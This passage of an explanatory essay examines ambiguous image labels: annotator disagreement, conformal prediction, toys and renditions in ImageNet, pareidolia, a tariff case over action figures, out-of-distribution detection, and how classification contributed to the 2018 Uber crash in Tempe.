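Collecting this many votes is expensive. *Learning from Hard Labels with Additional Supervision on Non-Hard-Labeled Classes* (2025) describes a cheaper method in which a few annotators each give the most likely class and its probability, the next most likely class, and a class they rule out.

### Selection frequency

Votes can also determine which photographs go into a test. In "Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?" (2019), Benjamin Recht and colleagues built a new test set, ImageNet-V2, by following ImageNet's original procedure as closely as they could. They measured each candidate picture's selection frequency, which is the share of workers who picked it as belonging to the class. They also measured this for the original validation images so that they could choose new pictures with similar frequencies.

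Models scored about 12 points lower on the matched set than on the original. The same models scored about 2 points higher than on the original when tested on a version made up of the pictures that workers had selected most often. A large part of a test score can therefore depend on how much agreement among workers the test's builders require.

Selection frequencies, unlike the shares in a soft label, don't have to add up to 1, because workers judge one class at a time. The unbaked bagel could have a frequency of 0.9 for both "bagel" and "dough".

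### Conformal prediction when experts disagree

Some systems answer with a set of classes instead of just one. Conformal prediction is a way of choosing the set so that it contains the correct label at least, say, 90% of the time. Developers set aside some labelled photographs and record the probability the classifier gives each one's label. With 99 photographs and a 90% target, the tenth-lowest of these probabilities becomes the threshold. For a new photograph, the system returns every class whose probability is at least that high. If the threshold were 0.3, a classifier that gave "bagel" 60%, "dough" 37% and "jigsaw puzzle" 3% would return both "bagel" and "dough". The guarantee assumes that new photographs come from the same source as the ones set aside, and it holds on average, not for each photograph.

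The guarantee also covers only the kind of label that the developers used to set the threshold. In *Conformal prediction under ambiguous ground truth*, Stutz, Roy and colleagues (2023) show what can go wrong with majority labels. They used photographs of skin conditions from 1,949 cases, with 419 possible conditions. Several dermatologists had ranked the conditions they thought plausible in each case, and the team combined these rankings into weights, giving higher-ranked conditions more weight. When the team first set the threshold using only the top-weighted condition in each case, with a target of 73%, the resulting sets covered just 62% of the dermatologists' combined weight. The sets could leave out serious conditions, such as melanoma, that some of the dermatologists had listed.

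The remedy was to draw ten labels at random for each case, in proportion to the weights, and set the threshold using all of them. Coverage then reached 73% on average, but the average set grew from 2.66 conditions to 4.57. The proof guarantees coverage of only 1 − 2α, where α is the permitted failure rate. Here α is 27%, so the guaranteed coverage is 46%. *E-Values Expand the Scope of Conformal Prediction* (2025) gives a different construction that guarantees the full 1 − α.

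Even then, the guarantee covers what dermatologists would say rather than the patient's actual condition. Stutz and colleagues point out that confirming the condition would often require invasive and expensive tests.

### What a 60/40 split can mean

Singh and colleagues argue that when annotators legitimately disagree, the distribution of their answers is the ground truth rather than a noisy estimate of it. One of their examples is an unclear photograph of an animal that people might reasonably label "cat" or "dog". This is a poor example because the animal is one or the other, however unclear the photograph. Much of the disagreement in CIFAR-10H probably also comes from unclear images rather than unclear categories. Peterson and colleagues chose tiny images partly because they produce varied answers, and say that people make few errors on sharp photographs when the categories don't overlap.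 The correct label for a blurry photograph of a cat is still "cat", although a model that matches a 60/40 vote on it has learned something useful about how people guess.

Vagueness can produce the same split even when no information is missing. The entry *Vagueness* in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science models the cutoff for "tall" as a bell curve centered on 180 cm, with a standard deviation of 5 cm. In this model, about 60% of people would call a 181.3 cm man tall, even if they all knew his exact height.

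Two groups may also use a word differently. Suppose 60% of people call a ring of dough a bagel as soon as the baker shapes it, and the other 40% do so only after it is baked. Nobody is unsure, so a model that reports a 60% chance of "bagel" for the unbaked ring matches the share of votes but no individual's view. Content moderators with different standards could produce the same pattern.

All three cases have the same soft label, and cross-entropy scores them identically. Telling them apart takes more information than the vote shares contain.

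Asking the same people again can help distinguish wavering from lasting differences between people. If everyone wavered, with a 60% chance of saying "bagel" each time, 48% of people would change their answer (2 × 0.6 × 0.4). If the split came from two groups with settled usages, almost nobody would. Hampton and colleagues asked 60 students in Chicago to judge items in eight categories twice, three to four weeks apart. On the most disputed items, about 35% of students gave the minority answer. If they had all wavered equally, about 46% of answers would have changed, but only about 18% did. Lasting differences between people therefore seem to explain much of the disagreement, although some students may have remembered their first answers.

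A lasting disagreement can still come from a mistake, and expert labels can help identify such mistakes. Hampton asked 20 more students which of the 1978 items were unfamiliar to them, and which belonged to a category only "technically speaking". Both factors helped explain answers that typicality had failed to predict. For sharks, stingrays and seahorses, some students said the animal was only technically a fish, and others said it was technically not a fish. A zoologist could settle this, since all three are fish. If experts still disagree when they have all the evidence they want, ignorance becomes a less likely explanation.

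A sharper photograph would settle many of the CIFAR-10H disputes, but telling people what the label is for seems to help less. Hampton and colleagues gave some students a technical purpose, such as writing tax rules for furniture, and others a practical one, such as organising a department store's stock database. The average share of minority answers was 18.6% with no stated purpose, 18.0% with a technical one and 17.1% with a practical one. The differences were not statistically significant. The clearest exception was tools in the department store, where the share fell from 21% to 17%, probably because students could picture how a store is laid out. When new students had to explain the purpose aloud before answering, disagreement in the technical group rose to 21%.

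People sometimes split between labels only because they had to choose one. Lin, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *The Demon is in Ambiguity*, found many photographs that fit several verbs from a fixed list, such as a classroom scene that shows both "teaching" and "writing". Asking about each label separately would reveal these cases. If most people accept both "bagel" and "dough", they don't disagree about the photograph, and a 60/40 split between the two labels shows only which word they prefer.

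## Drawings, toys, statues and reflections

Volkov and colleagues' annotators repeatedly asked whether a toy gun is a toy or a gun. More information would not have helped them, because an annotator can know a toy gun's maker and material, and that it cannot fire, and still not know which label to give it.

Whether a toy gun counts as a gun depends on why someone is asking. A police force counting the firearms in a city would leave toy guns out. Airport security staff in the United States keep realistic replicas out of the cabin along with real guns, because other passengers might not be able to tell them apart. A parent can correctly call a water pistol a gun when telling a child to put it down. These people could all agree about the object while using "gun" in different ways.

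### "Toy", "fake" and "stone" before a noun

Linguists classify modifiers by how they change what a noun applies to. If ‖N‖ is the set of things the noun N applies to, a modifier A is subsective when ‖A N‖ ⊆ ‖N‖, and privative when ‖A N‖ ∩ ‖N‖ = ∅. "Skilful" is subsective, because every skilful surgeon is a surgeon. "Fake" is the standard example of a privative modifier, because a fake gun is supposedly never a gun. "Toy" in "toy gun" and "stone" in "stone lion" seem to be privative too.

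In "Privative Adjectives: Subsective plus Coercion" (2010), Barbara Partee argued that these modifiers are really subsective. People ask "Is that gun real or fake?", but if fake guns were never guns, calling the thing "that gun" would already answer the question. Partee proposed that "fake" makes listeners stretch "gun" to cover things that look like guns, and then picks out the ones that only look like guns. In "Prototype Theory and Compositionality" (1995), she and Hans Kamp had suggested that listeners do this because they try to interpret a word so that it applies to some things in the context and not to others. No animal is made of stone, so "stone lion" would apply to nothing unless "lion" also covered statues.

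This fits the way visitors to a sculpture gallery say "the lion" without adding "stone". It doesn't explain how widely a noun can apply, and the modifiers don't have the same effect on every noun. A fake Rolex is still a watch, and a toy poodle is a dog. But if Partee is right, "a toy gun is a gun" is true in the wide sense of "gun" and false in the narrow one. Two people who disagree about it may be using different senses, and the bare class names on a list like ImageNet's don't show which sense to use.

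### What the datasets count as members

ImageNet instructed workers to choose photographs and discouraged paintings and drawings. That rule doesn't settle what to do with toys, because a photograph of a plush cat is still a photograph.

Later researchers collected renditions to test whether classifiers could recognise objects without the textures of a photograph. Haohan Wang and colleagues released ImageNet-Sketch, a set of 50,889 black-and-white drawings, in 2019. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues introduced ImageNet-R in "The Many Faces of Robustness" (2021). It has 30,000 renditions from 200 classes, including paintings, toys, tattoos and origami figures. In both collections, each rendition is labelled as the class it depicts. A standard network misclassified about 8% of ordinary ImageNet pictures from the 200 ImageNet-R classes and about 64% of the ImageNet-R renditions.

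Some of these labels are also wrong. Volkov and colleagues looked at pictures on which two very different models agreed, and counted how often the shared answer contradicted the label. This happened for 13.4% of the pictures in ImageNet-Sketch on which the models agreed, compared with 4.7% in ImageNet. From the difference, they estimate that at least 2,861 sketches are mislabeled. The estimate assumes that the two models make the same mistake no more often on drawings than on photographs, which is doubtful.

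ReImageNet keeps the class label and adds a "rendition" tag. A picture of a woollen cucumber, for example, has the labels "cucumber" and "wool" as well as the tag. Researchers can then include renditions or leave them out, depending on what they want to measure. Leaving them out would empty the triceratops class, however, because nobody can photograph a living triceratops, so every picture in the class is a rendition.

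Volkov and colleagues also used the tags to score models on renditions and reflections separately. The table covers pictures with a single valid class, and the last two columns give the difference in percentage points from each model's accuracy on all such pictures.

| Model | All single-label pictures (%) | Renditions (%) | Difference for renditions | Difference for reflections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
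| GPT-5.4 | 77.9 | 75.6 | −2.3 | −2.4 |
| Qwen3-VL | 76.0 | 74.6 | −1.3 | +1.2 |
| Gemma 4 | 74.5 | 72.9 | −1.6 | −0.4 |
| SigLIP | 88.5 | 84.9 | −3.7 | +1.8 |
| SigLIP2 | 89.1 | 84.9 | −4.2 | +2.1 |
| SigLIP2-g | 89.7 | 85.9 | −3.8 | +3.7 |
| DINOv3 | 89.0 | 81.7 | −7.3 | +0.5 |
| EfficientNetV2 | 88.8 | 79.0 | −9.8 | +2.5 |
| EfficientNet-L2 | 90.8 | 84.9 | −5.9 | −0.4 |
| EVA-02 | 91.5 | 87.3 | −4.2 | +1.5 |

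Every model did worse on renditions. The drop was smallest for the three multimodal language models, and Volkov and colleagues suggest that learning from language helps models cope with unusual styles. But with only 410 renditions, chance could easily move a score by two points, so the multimodal models' drops may be noise, though EfficientNetV2's is much too large for that. And EVA-02 still beats GPT-5.4 on renditions by almost 12 points. The mix of classes also matters, because up to 50 of the 410 pictures could be of triceratops, a class that ImageNet-trained classifiers learned entirely from renditions.

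These scores don't show whether a model counts a toy as a member of the class. A classifier trained on ImageNet has to choose one of 1,000 classes, which include revolvers and rifles but not toys in general. It may answer "revolver" for a toy revolver only because no other class is closer. A multimodal language model can answer "toy revolver", but the scoring software then replaces this with the closest class name, which is probably "revolver". Wrong answers are just as hard to interpret, because an unfamiliar drawing style could cause them. A better test would ask whether each picture shows a real revolver and, separately, whether it shows something that looks like one.

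Unlike a toy, a reflection comes from a real member of the class, so labelling it is easy to defend. In one barbershop photograph, the annotators labelled a television that is visible only in the mirror. Reflections make counting harder, because the annotators label them even when the object itself is in the picture, so one cat beside a mirror can count as two. Reflections had no consistent effect on accuracy, and with only 228 pictures, most of the differences could be due to chance.

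### A mug shaped like a cow

In *The Ventral Visual Pathway Represents Animal Appearance over Animacy* (2019), Bracci, Ritchie and colleagues used nine sets of three pictures. Each set had an animal, an ordinary object and a lookalike, such as a cow, a mug and a cow-shaped mug. Sixteen adults viewed the pictures in a brain scanner. In some runs they said whether each picture showed a living animal, and in others whether it looked like an animal.

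The researchers were interested in the ventral occipitotemporal cortex, a region on the underside of the brain that is involved in recognising objects. For each pair of pictures i and j, they calculated the correlation r(i, j) between the two patterns of activity in the region, and turned it into a distance:

d(i, j) = 1 − r(i, j)

Suppose the pattern for the cow mug correlated at 0.7 with the pattern for the cow and at 0.2 with the pattern for the plain mug. The distances would be 0.3 and 0.8, so the cow mug would be closer to the cow. The researchers compared the distances for all 351 pairs with two idealised sets of distances, one grouping lookalikes with animals and the other with objects.

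The region's activity was closer to the first pattern, even in runs where people had to say that the cow mug was not a living animal. Two networks trained on ImageNet grouped the lookalikes with the objects instead. People who arranged the pictures on a screen by similarity also separated them mainly into animals and objects, with the lookalikes somewhat nearer the objects.

Chen, Leys and colleagues (2023), in *The representational dynamics of the animal appearance bias in human visual cortex*, tested when this grouping appears. They showed the same 27 pictures to 30 people and recorded electrical activity from the scalp. They trained a simple classifier to use the recordings to tell the kinds of picture apart. About a tenth of a second after a picture appeared, the classifier could separate lookalikes from ordinary objects almost as well as it could separate animals from objects. It was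 much worse at separating lookalikes from animals, particularly between 80 and 272 milliseconds. Signals that the lookalikes were objects appeared later and were weaker.

In the responses recorded in time, the viewers correctly said that a lookalike was not a living animal 93% of the time, and that it looked like an animal 92% of the time. They took about 0.7 seconds to answer either question. "Animate" covers several properties, and an object can have some of them without the others. *Disentangling five dimensions of animacy in human brain and behaviour* measured looking like an animal separately from having agency and being able to move, and found that looking like an animal helped explain activity in higher visual areas.

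Lookalikes share eyes, limbs and curves with animals, so the early response might be to those features alone. Boger and Firestone (2026), in *Perceiving animacy in 'identical' images*, avoided this problem with AI-generated pictures that look like one thing upright and another when rotated, such as a dog and a boot. People found a target about a tenth of a second faster when it was the only animal among objects, or the only object among animals, than when everything was the same kind. The pixels were the same in both conditions, so the features of the individual pictures cannot easily explain the faster search. Boger and Firestone accept that people may instead have been responding to whether things were natural or man-made.

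In *A computational deep learning investigation of animacy perception in the human brain*, Duyck, Costantino and colleagues (2024) tried to get a network to group the pictures as the visual cortex does. They retrained the last two layers of AlexNet, an early ImageNet classifier, to put lookalikes in the same category as animals. They also tested networks with other features of human vision that might explain the grouping. The table gives average distances for 99 new pictures, scaled so that each network's overall average is 1.

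| Network | Distance from lookalikes to animals | Distance from lookalikes to objects |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, trained on ImageNet | 1.18 | 0.77 |
| Retrained with lookalikes as animals | 0.53 | 1.47 |
| Retrained with lookalikes as objects | 1.70 | 0.37 |
| Retrained on animals and objects, without lookalikes | 1.62 | 0.38 |
| Retrained on faces, bodies and objects | 1.52 | 0.38 |
| Trained to rely more on shape than texture | 1.17 | 0.81 |
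| Trained on more everyday categories | 1.15 | 0.81 |
| AlexNet with feedback connections | 1.21 | 0.73 |
| CLIP, trained on pictures and their captions | 1.02 | 1.02 |

Only the network that had learned to treat lookalikes as animals placed them closer to animals. Its training rewarded that grouping, so the result is partly built in, but the grouping did carry over to new pictures. The retrained network matched the brain only roughly. Its distances had a correlation of 0.18 with those in the front part of the human region, compared with 0.08 for the original network. Duyck and colleagues think people most likely acquire the bias in childhood, when many meet toy animals before real ones, but they accept that evolution could have produced it instead.

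CLIP placed the lookalikes exactly in the middle. A captioning system built on CLIP described the cow mug as a coffee cup with a cow on it, which is close to what a person might say. But it recognised only four of the nine lookalikes as animal-shaped objects.

Similar responses to two objects in a brain or a network are therefore weak evidence that the objects belong to the same category. The visual cortex groups the cow mug with cows even in people who know it is a mug. Standard networks group it with mugs, but this need not mean that they distinguish real animals from imitations. ImageNet has a class for coffee mugs, and training on it probably rewards a network for ignoring how a mug is decorated.

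### Faces without a person

In pareidolia, people see faces in things like clouds, electrical sockets and coffee stains without believing that anyone is there. In *Seeing Faces in Things*, Hamilton, Stent and colleagues (2024) collected 5,000 web pictures of such faces, drew a box around each face and judged 47% of the faces to be accidental. A face carved into wood is a rendition, but a face seen in the grain represents nothing, because nobody made it to look like one. The dataset counts both as faces, because its ground truth is a box wherever an annotator saw a face.

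The team tested RetinaFace, a leading detector of human faces, by average precision, a score that rewards finding faces and penalises false alarms. They retrained two versions of the detector on different kinds of picture:

| Retrained on | Smaller version (%) | Larger version (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Human faces | 9.8 | 3.6 |
| Animal faces | 16.7 | 15.4 |
| Faces in objects | 33.9 | 27.1 |

For the larger version, training on animal faces closed half the gap between training on human faces and training on faces in objects, but for the smaller version it closed less than a third. Hamilton and colleagues suggest that people see faces in objects partly because they evolved to notice animals as well as other people.

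The detector scores badly here because the ground truth now includes everything that people see as a face, such as an electrical socket. Ignoring the socket would be correct if the task were to find people in photographs.

When a system answers in words, the wording of the question can also change the answer. Chen, Soydaner and Saunders (2026), in *Faces in Things, Faces in Nothing*, asked several models to classify Hamilton and colleagues' faces as human, animal, cartoon, alien or other. They focused on faces that the original annotators had not seen as human-like. In a sample of 400, the multimodal language model LLaVA-1.5 classified 11% as human when the prompt gave only the category names, but 59% when it described the categories as kinds of face. For Qwen2-VL, the share rose from 9% to 51%.

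To check whether the models were responding to a face at all, the team repeated the test with the faces cut into tiles and shuffled, and with plain patches of the average colour. With the longer descriptions, LLaVA-1.5 answered "human" for 25% of the shuffled pictures and none of the plain patches, while Qwen2-VL did so for 59% of the shuffled pictures and every plain patch. When asked to describe 20 of the patches, Qwen2-VL reported a person in all of them. Both are small models from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones may do better. The plain patches are still a useful check on any model, because a "human" answer is little evidence that the model detected a face if it gives the same answer for a beige square.

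Cartoons, masks and mirror images are harder to classify than sockets that look like faces. Software that blurs bystanders in street photographs should blur a passer-by's reflection in a shop window but not a cartoon on a billboard. Software that indexes comic books needs to detect cartoon faces, and a camera that counts the people in a room should ignore reflections. Who is wearing a mask is a fact the image may hide, but whether the mask itself counts as a face depends on what the detector is for.

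### Toy Biz v. United States

In 1994 Toy Biz imported action figures of Marvel comic-book characters from China. The US charged a 12% tariff on "dolls representing only human beings" and 6.8% on toys representing animals or non-human creatures. The customs service classified the figures as dolls because they had human heads, hair, arms and muscles. Toy Biz argued that their claws, wings and tentacles made them non-human.

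In *Toy Biz, Inc. v. United States* (2000), the US Court of International Trade declined to choose between the two headings because the parties still disagreed about relevant facts. They later agreed on the facts, and the court had samples and pictures of the figures, but the parties still disagreed about the classification.

Judge Barzilay (2003), in *Toy Biz, Inc. v. United States*, ruled for the company on the action figures. She distinguished representing a human from resembling one. The tariff's explanatory notes put angels, robots and devils under other toys, even if they looked mostly human, and no toy could belong under both that heading and the one for dolls. If "representing" meant only "resembling", an angel would belong under both. She concluded that a doll had to stand for a human being or serve as an example of one.

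By this standard the X-Men were not dolls. Most had at least one non-human feature, and popular culture and the packaging presented them as mutants. One figure, Longshot, looked like a young man with long blond hair, so Barzilay relied on the story printed on its package. A photograph alone would not have been enough to classify it. She added that a manufacturer could not avoid the doll heading just by calling a toy non-human.

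Other figures were harder to classify. Barzilay called Mole Man, whose packaging described him as human, "truly a close call". She classified him as non-human because of his troll-like features, his fantastic story and the superhuman characters sold in the same series. Kingpin is a large man in a suit with no superhuman powers. Barzilay accepted that a doll could be a caricature of a human being, but decided that Kingpin's huge body, small head and place in the Spider-Man story made him something else. This is the least convincing part of the ruling, since caricatures typically exaggerate proportions. Barzilay seems to have stipulated that Kingpin was not human rather than discovered it from what the figure represented.

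The customs service had not been consistent either. It had classified trolls as "other toys" but a stuffed elf as a doll, and Barzilay could not see how it reconciled the two. It had also classified Spider-Man as non-human because of how his head looked in the mask. Toy Biz withdrew its claim about a figure of Peter Parker, who is Spider-Man without the mask.

By 2002 the United States had removed the duty on all toys. The two headings remained, but Barzilay noted that her decision might matter only for past imports.

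## Objects that fit none of the known categories

ImageNet has a class for bagels but none for donuts, so a standard ImageNet classifier has no correct answer for a photograph of a donut. Softmax still divides 100% of the probability among the 1,000 available classes. The classifier can come closest to answering "none of these" by giving each class 0.1%, but standard training never rewards that output because every training photograph has a label.

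A donut is out-of-distribution for this classifier, meaning that it is unlike the objects in the training data. It also belongs to none of the classifier's categories. Developers usually handle such objects with a detector, a formula that scores how well each picture fits the known categories. If the score falls below a threshold, the system can decline to answer, ask a person or, in a vehicle, move to a safe state. Researchers typically set the threshold so that 95% of pictures from known categories pass, then measure the false acceptance rate, which is the share of pictures of other objects that also pass. A detector that scored pictures at random would have a false acceptance rate of 95%.

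### Four detection scores

The simplest score is the maximum softmax probability, which is the probability of the classifier's top answer:

S(x) = the largest of p(1), p(2), …, p(K)

A low top softmax probability suggests an object outside the known classes, but softmax depends only on the differences between the class scores. Suppose a three-class classifier gives a bagel the scores (10, 2, 2) and a donut the scores (8, 0, 0). The top probability is 99.93% for both, because adding 2 to every score multiplies every exponential by the same factor, which cancels when softmax divides by their sum.

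In *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020) proposed a score that keeps the overall level:

E(x) = −ln[exp(s(1)) + exp(s(2)) + … + exp(s(K))]

Lower energy means a more familiar object. The energy is about −10.0 for the bagel and −8.0 for the donut, so a threshold of −9 would accept the bagel and reject the donut. In a real example from the paper, a network trained on CIFAR-10 gave a top probability of 1.0 for a CIFAR-10 picture and 0.99 for a picture from a set of house numbers, but the energies were −11.19 and −7.11. Over six collections of unfamiliar pictures, switching from top probability to energy cut the average false acceptance rate from 51% to 33%. Liu and colleagues argue that training tends to lower the energy of familiar pictures. The effect is indirect, because the training penalty is the same for (10, 2, 2) as for (8, 0, 0).

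Other detectors use the network's features, the list of numbers it computes just before the class scores. The best-known measure is the Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class:

D(x) = the smallest value, over all classes c, of (z − μ(c)) Σ⁻¹ (z − μ(c))ᵀ

Here z is the picture's features, μ(c) is the average for training pictures of class c, and Σ is a matrix that records how much the features vary within classes. Suppose two independent features have variances of 4 and 0.25, and a picture differs from the bagel average by 2 on each. The distance is 2²/4 + 2²/0.25 = 1 + 16 = 17. The second feature counts for more because it varies less within classes.

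Image-text matching models need no training on the particular list of classes. Ming, Cai and colleagues (2022), in *Delving into Out-of-Distribution Detection with Vision-Language Representations*, compared each picture with sentences such as "this is a photo of a bagel". If m(k) is the similarity between the picture and the sentence for class k, their score is:

M(x) = the largest value, over all classes k, of exp(m(k)/τ) / [exp(m(1)/τ) + … + exp(m(K)/τ)]

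The constant τ controls how strongly the score exaggerates small differences. In this method, an object is "foreign" if no name on the chosen list fits it. A donut is foreign to ImageNet's list, even if the model was trained on thousands of captioned images of donuts, until someone adds "donut" to the list.

### Known objects in the foreign test sets

ImageNet-O is a test set of 2,000 pictures meant to show objects outside the 1,000 standard ImageNet classes. Its builders took pictures from the full ImageNet collection, leaving out those classes, and kept the ones that a classifier confidently assigned to a standard class. Sometimes the classifier was confident because the picture did show an object from that class. In *In or Out?*, Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023) inspected 400 of the pictures and, ignoring unclear cases, found an object from a standard class in 20.2% of them. Guo describes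 much the same problem in tests made up of classifiers' mistakes.

Some of this contamination comes from overlapping classes. The full collection has a class for pickles, for instance, which overlaps with the standard class "cucumber". Other known objects appear in the pictures by accident, such as the plate in a picture of a table knife. Either way, the test can penalise a better model. In one picture of a flying fox, a large bat, a strong classifier confidently recognised the oranges in the background, which counted as a failure to reject the picture. A weaker classifier answered "squirrel monkey" with low confidence and got credit for rejecting it.

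Bitterwolf and colleagues built a cleaner test, NINCO, with 5,879 pictures from 64 classes outside the known categories. They checked every picture themselves and dropped any that might contain a known object. The best detector in their comparison still accepted 84% of the donuts, mostly as bagels, and 98% of the Galápagos fur seals, mostly as sea lions. People also find the seals hard to identify, but the pictures contain enough information to do it. A similar network trained on the full ImageNet collection, which has a fur seal class, classified 92% of them as fur seals.

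Methods that did well on photographs could still fail on simpler images. One network using Mahalanobis distance accepted as a known object every plain black image, which a covered or broken camera could easily produce.

### The wrong question

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) argues that these methods measure something other than whether an object belongs to a known class. Softmax and energy scores measure how strongly a classifier favours its known labels, and feature distance shows whether a picture produces unusual features. A classifier trained only on cats and dogs may confidently call an airplane a cat if the airplane has the features that separate cats from dogs.

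Li and colleagues demonstrated the problem by training a network on airplanes, cats and trucks, then showing it dogs. Its training had not required it to distinguish cats from dogs, and the features of the two largely overlapped. Given a picture from a known category and a picture of a dog, Mahalanobis distance ranked the first as more familiar only 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

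The opposite error affects pictures with several correct labels. If a classifier splits its probability between "bagel" and "dough" for the unbaked bagel, its top probability is low, so a softmax detector may reject the picture even though both labels are correct. In the team's tests, scores of this kind ranked multi-label ImageNet pictures above foreign ones only about 60% of the time.

Developers can add a class for "anything else", but they must choose examples to train it on. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of the extra class. The network reliably put bottles and cans in the extra class, but not hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines than like cups.

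These experiments show only that a detector isn't guaranteed to work. Training on three classes does little to make a network learn what dogs look like, but training on a thousand makes it learn many features. Li and colleagues accept that training on more classes and pictures helps. But they estimate that even with the largest network they tested, any detector based on its features would rank a picture from outside the known classes as more familiar than a known one over 5% of the time on a hard test. This is because those features don't distinguish some outside pictures from known ones.

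### Foreign objects inside ImageNet

In *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) found objects in ImageNet's validation set that belong to none of its classes. They started with 2,597 pictures that the ReImageNet annotators had marked either "uncertain" or "no ImageNet-1k class". Two new annotators examined each picture using a description from GPT-5.4, a reverse image search and lists of similar classes. A third joined them when they disagreed, and the picture stayed unresolved unless all three agreed.

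They identified 655 pictures of objects from outside the list, such as a Denison barb, a fish that ImageNet had labelled an electric ray. Another 962 pictures showed a listed class, including 197 (about 42%) of the 474 that earlier annotators had marked as having no ImageNet class. People find it hard to be sure that none of 1,000 definitions applies. The other 980 pictures stayed unresolved, though many may have been too blurred or damaged to judge.

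The table combines these results with the earlier inspection. The last column shows results for the classifier EVA-02, using whichever of 21 detectors did best on each set. Choosing the detector after seeing the results makes all of these figures look slightly better than they should.

| Test set | Pictures with a known object (%) | False acceptance rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist plants | 2.5 | 1.2 |
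| OpenImage-O | 4.9 | 5.8 |
| ImageNet-O | 20.2 | 18.0 |
| Textures | 25.6 | 21.2 |
| Places | 59.5 | 25.3 |
| Species | 57.0 | 40.2 |
| NINCO | removed by hand | 16.9 |
| Fi-ImageNet-1k | removed by hand | 65.0 |

For the uncleaned sets, the last column mixes real mistakes with correct recognition of known objects. Fi-ImageNet-1k is hard because it consists of lookalikes that ImageNet's original workers had approved as examples of a known class. More than half of its pictures show a close relative of the class on the label. A system in ordinary use would probably also meet easier cases.

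Using ImageNet's own pictures removes one shortcut. When foreign pictures come from a separate collection, a detector can respond to differences in how the collections were made instead of to what the pictures show. *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty* (2026) attributes an inflated gain in detection to this kind of cue.

Rozumnyi and colleagues also tested matching models that had a second list, of foreign names. The score is:

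s(x) = A / (A + B)

The score is A / (A + B), where A is the picture's total similarity to the ImageNet names and B is its total similarity to the foreign names, both computed after an exponential like the one in Ming and colleagues' formula. Suppose a picture of a donut has A = 3. If "donut" is on the foreign list, B might be 9 and the score 0.25. Without that word, B might be 1 and the score 0.75, which could be high enough for the donut to pass as an ImageNet object.

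The choice of foreign names made a large difference. The best matching model, SigLIP2-g, had a false acceptance rate of 71.8% with no foreign list and 68.9% with one drawn from WordNet. The rate fell to 51.3% when a language model supplied about 20 close relatives of each ImageNet class, and to 6.0% when the researchers supplied the correct names of the 655 foreign objects. The model could already match most of these pictures to the right name if it was on the list, but names for unforeseen objects cannot be added in advance. Choosing a detector in advance is also difficult, since *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus* (2026) finds that rankings of detectors of this type do not transfer from one test to another.

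### A new kind or a familiar kind in a new form

Researchers distinguish a semantic shift, in which a new class appears, from a covariate shift, in which a known class looks different. Li and colleagues' examples of covariate shift include typed digits instead of handwritten ones and cartoons instead of photographs. A system should flag a new class but should usually recognise a known class that looks different. These aims can conflict. When Li and colleagues trained a network to give uncertain predictions for a collection of foreign pictures, its accuracy on altered pictures of known classes fell by more than 10%.

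Telling the two shifts apart requires deciding what belongs to a category. A cartoon cat is a familiar kind in a new form only if it counts as a cat, which raises the same problem as toy guns. Bitterwolf and colleagues faced a similar problem with orangutans. ImageNet treats "orangutan" and "Pongo pygmaeus" as names for one class, but the Latin name covers only the Bornean species. A Sumatran orangutan fits only the first name, so they left it out of NINCO. They did count northern elephant seals as outside the sea lion class, partly because elephant seals lack the external ears that sea lions have.

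New artifacts make it harder to decide where a known class ends. WordNet defines the ImageNet class "motor scooter, scooter" as a vehicle with small wheels and a low-powered gasoline engine. An electric scooter of the same shape does not meet this definition, although most people would call it a scooter. The stand-up electric scooters that people rent in cities are also called scooters, but they look quite different from a motor scooter. Two labellers who knew everything about these stand-up scooters could still disagree about whether they are a new form of the known class or a new class.

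NINCO's rule bars a picture from counting as foreign if it fits any of a known class's names, so both electric scooters would have to be left out of the test. This makes the scoring fair, but it also removes unclear cases. The foreign objects that remain, such as donuts and fur seals, have ordinary names and clear membership, so these tests provide almost no evidence about open texture.

### The Tempe crash

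On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car operated by Uber struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car's software could classify an object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other". The NTSB, the US transportation safety board, found that the software first detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact and never classified her as a pedestrian.

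| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle | none |
| 5.2 | other | stationary |
| 4.2 | vehicle | stationary |
| 3.9 | vehicle | along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | alternating between vehicle and other | alternating between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | bicycle | stationary |
| 2.5 | bicycle | along the next lane |
| 1.5 | other | stationary, partly in the car's path |
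| 1.2 | bicycle | in the car's lane |

The software used an object's earlier positions and a goal typical of its category to predict where it would go. The typical goal for vehicles and bicycles, for example, was to follow their lane. Each time the classification changed, the software stopped using the earlier positions, which were the evidence that the woman was crossing the road. If the classification then stayed the same for a moment, the software predicted that she would travel along the lane like traffic.

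The woman was a less common example of a known category, pedestrians, rather than a new kind of object or a borderline case. She was walking beside a bicycle outside a crosswalk, and the NTSB found that the design did not account for jaywalkers. A better detector of foreign objects might not have helped, because the software already had a category for unknown objects and treated everything in it as stationary.

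The classifications were only part of what went wrong. The software detected the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, but it was designed to delay braking for one second to guard against false alarms. The operator, who was supposed to intervene, had been looking down and streaming a television show on her phone. The NTSB also criticised Uber's safety culture and its supervision of operators. Uber later changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its classification changes.

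### When "obstacle, moving" is enough

Software can often avoid a collision using only an object's position and speed. If an object is 7 metres to the side of a car's path and moving towards it at 1.4 metres per second, a normal walking pace, it will reach the path in 5 seconds. A car travelling at 20 metres per second, about 45 miles per hour, covers 100 metres in that time. Braking at 7 metres per second squared, the most the Uber software would apply, the car could stop in about 29 metres. The calculation is the same for a pedestrian, a bicycle or a new kind of machine that has no name yet. The software has to track the object from moment to moment, but it does not have to classify it.

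The Volvo that Uber had modified came with its own emergency braking, which was switched off during the test. In Volvo's simulations, this system avoided the woman in 17 of 20 variations of her movement and hit her at under 10 miles per hour in the other three. The simulations assumed perfect sensors. Volvo had also designed the system to recognise pedestrians, cyclists and large animals, so the results don't show that a car can do without categories.

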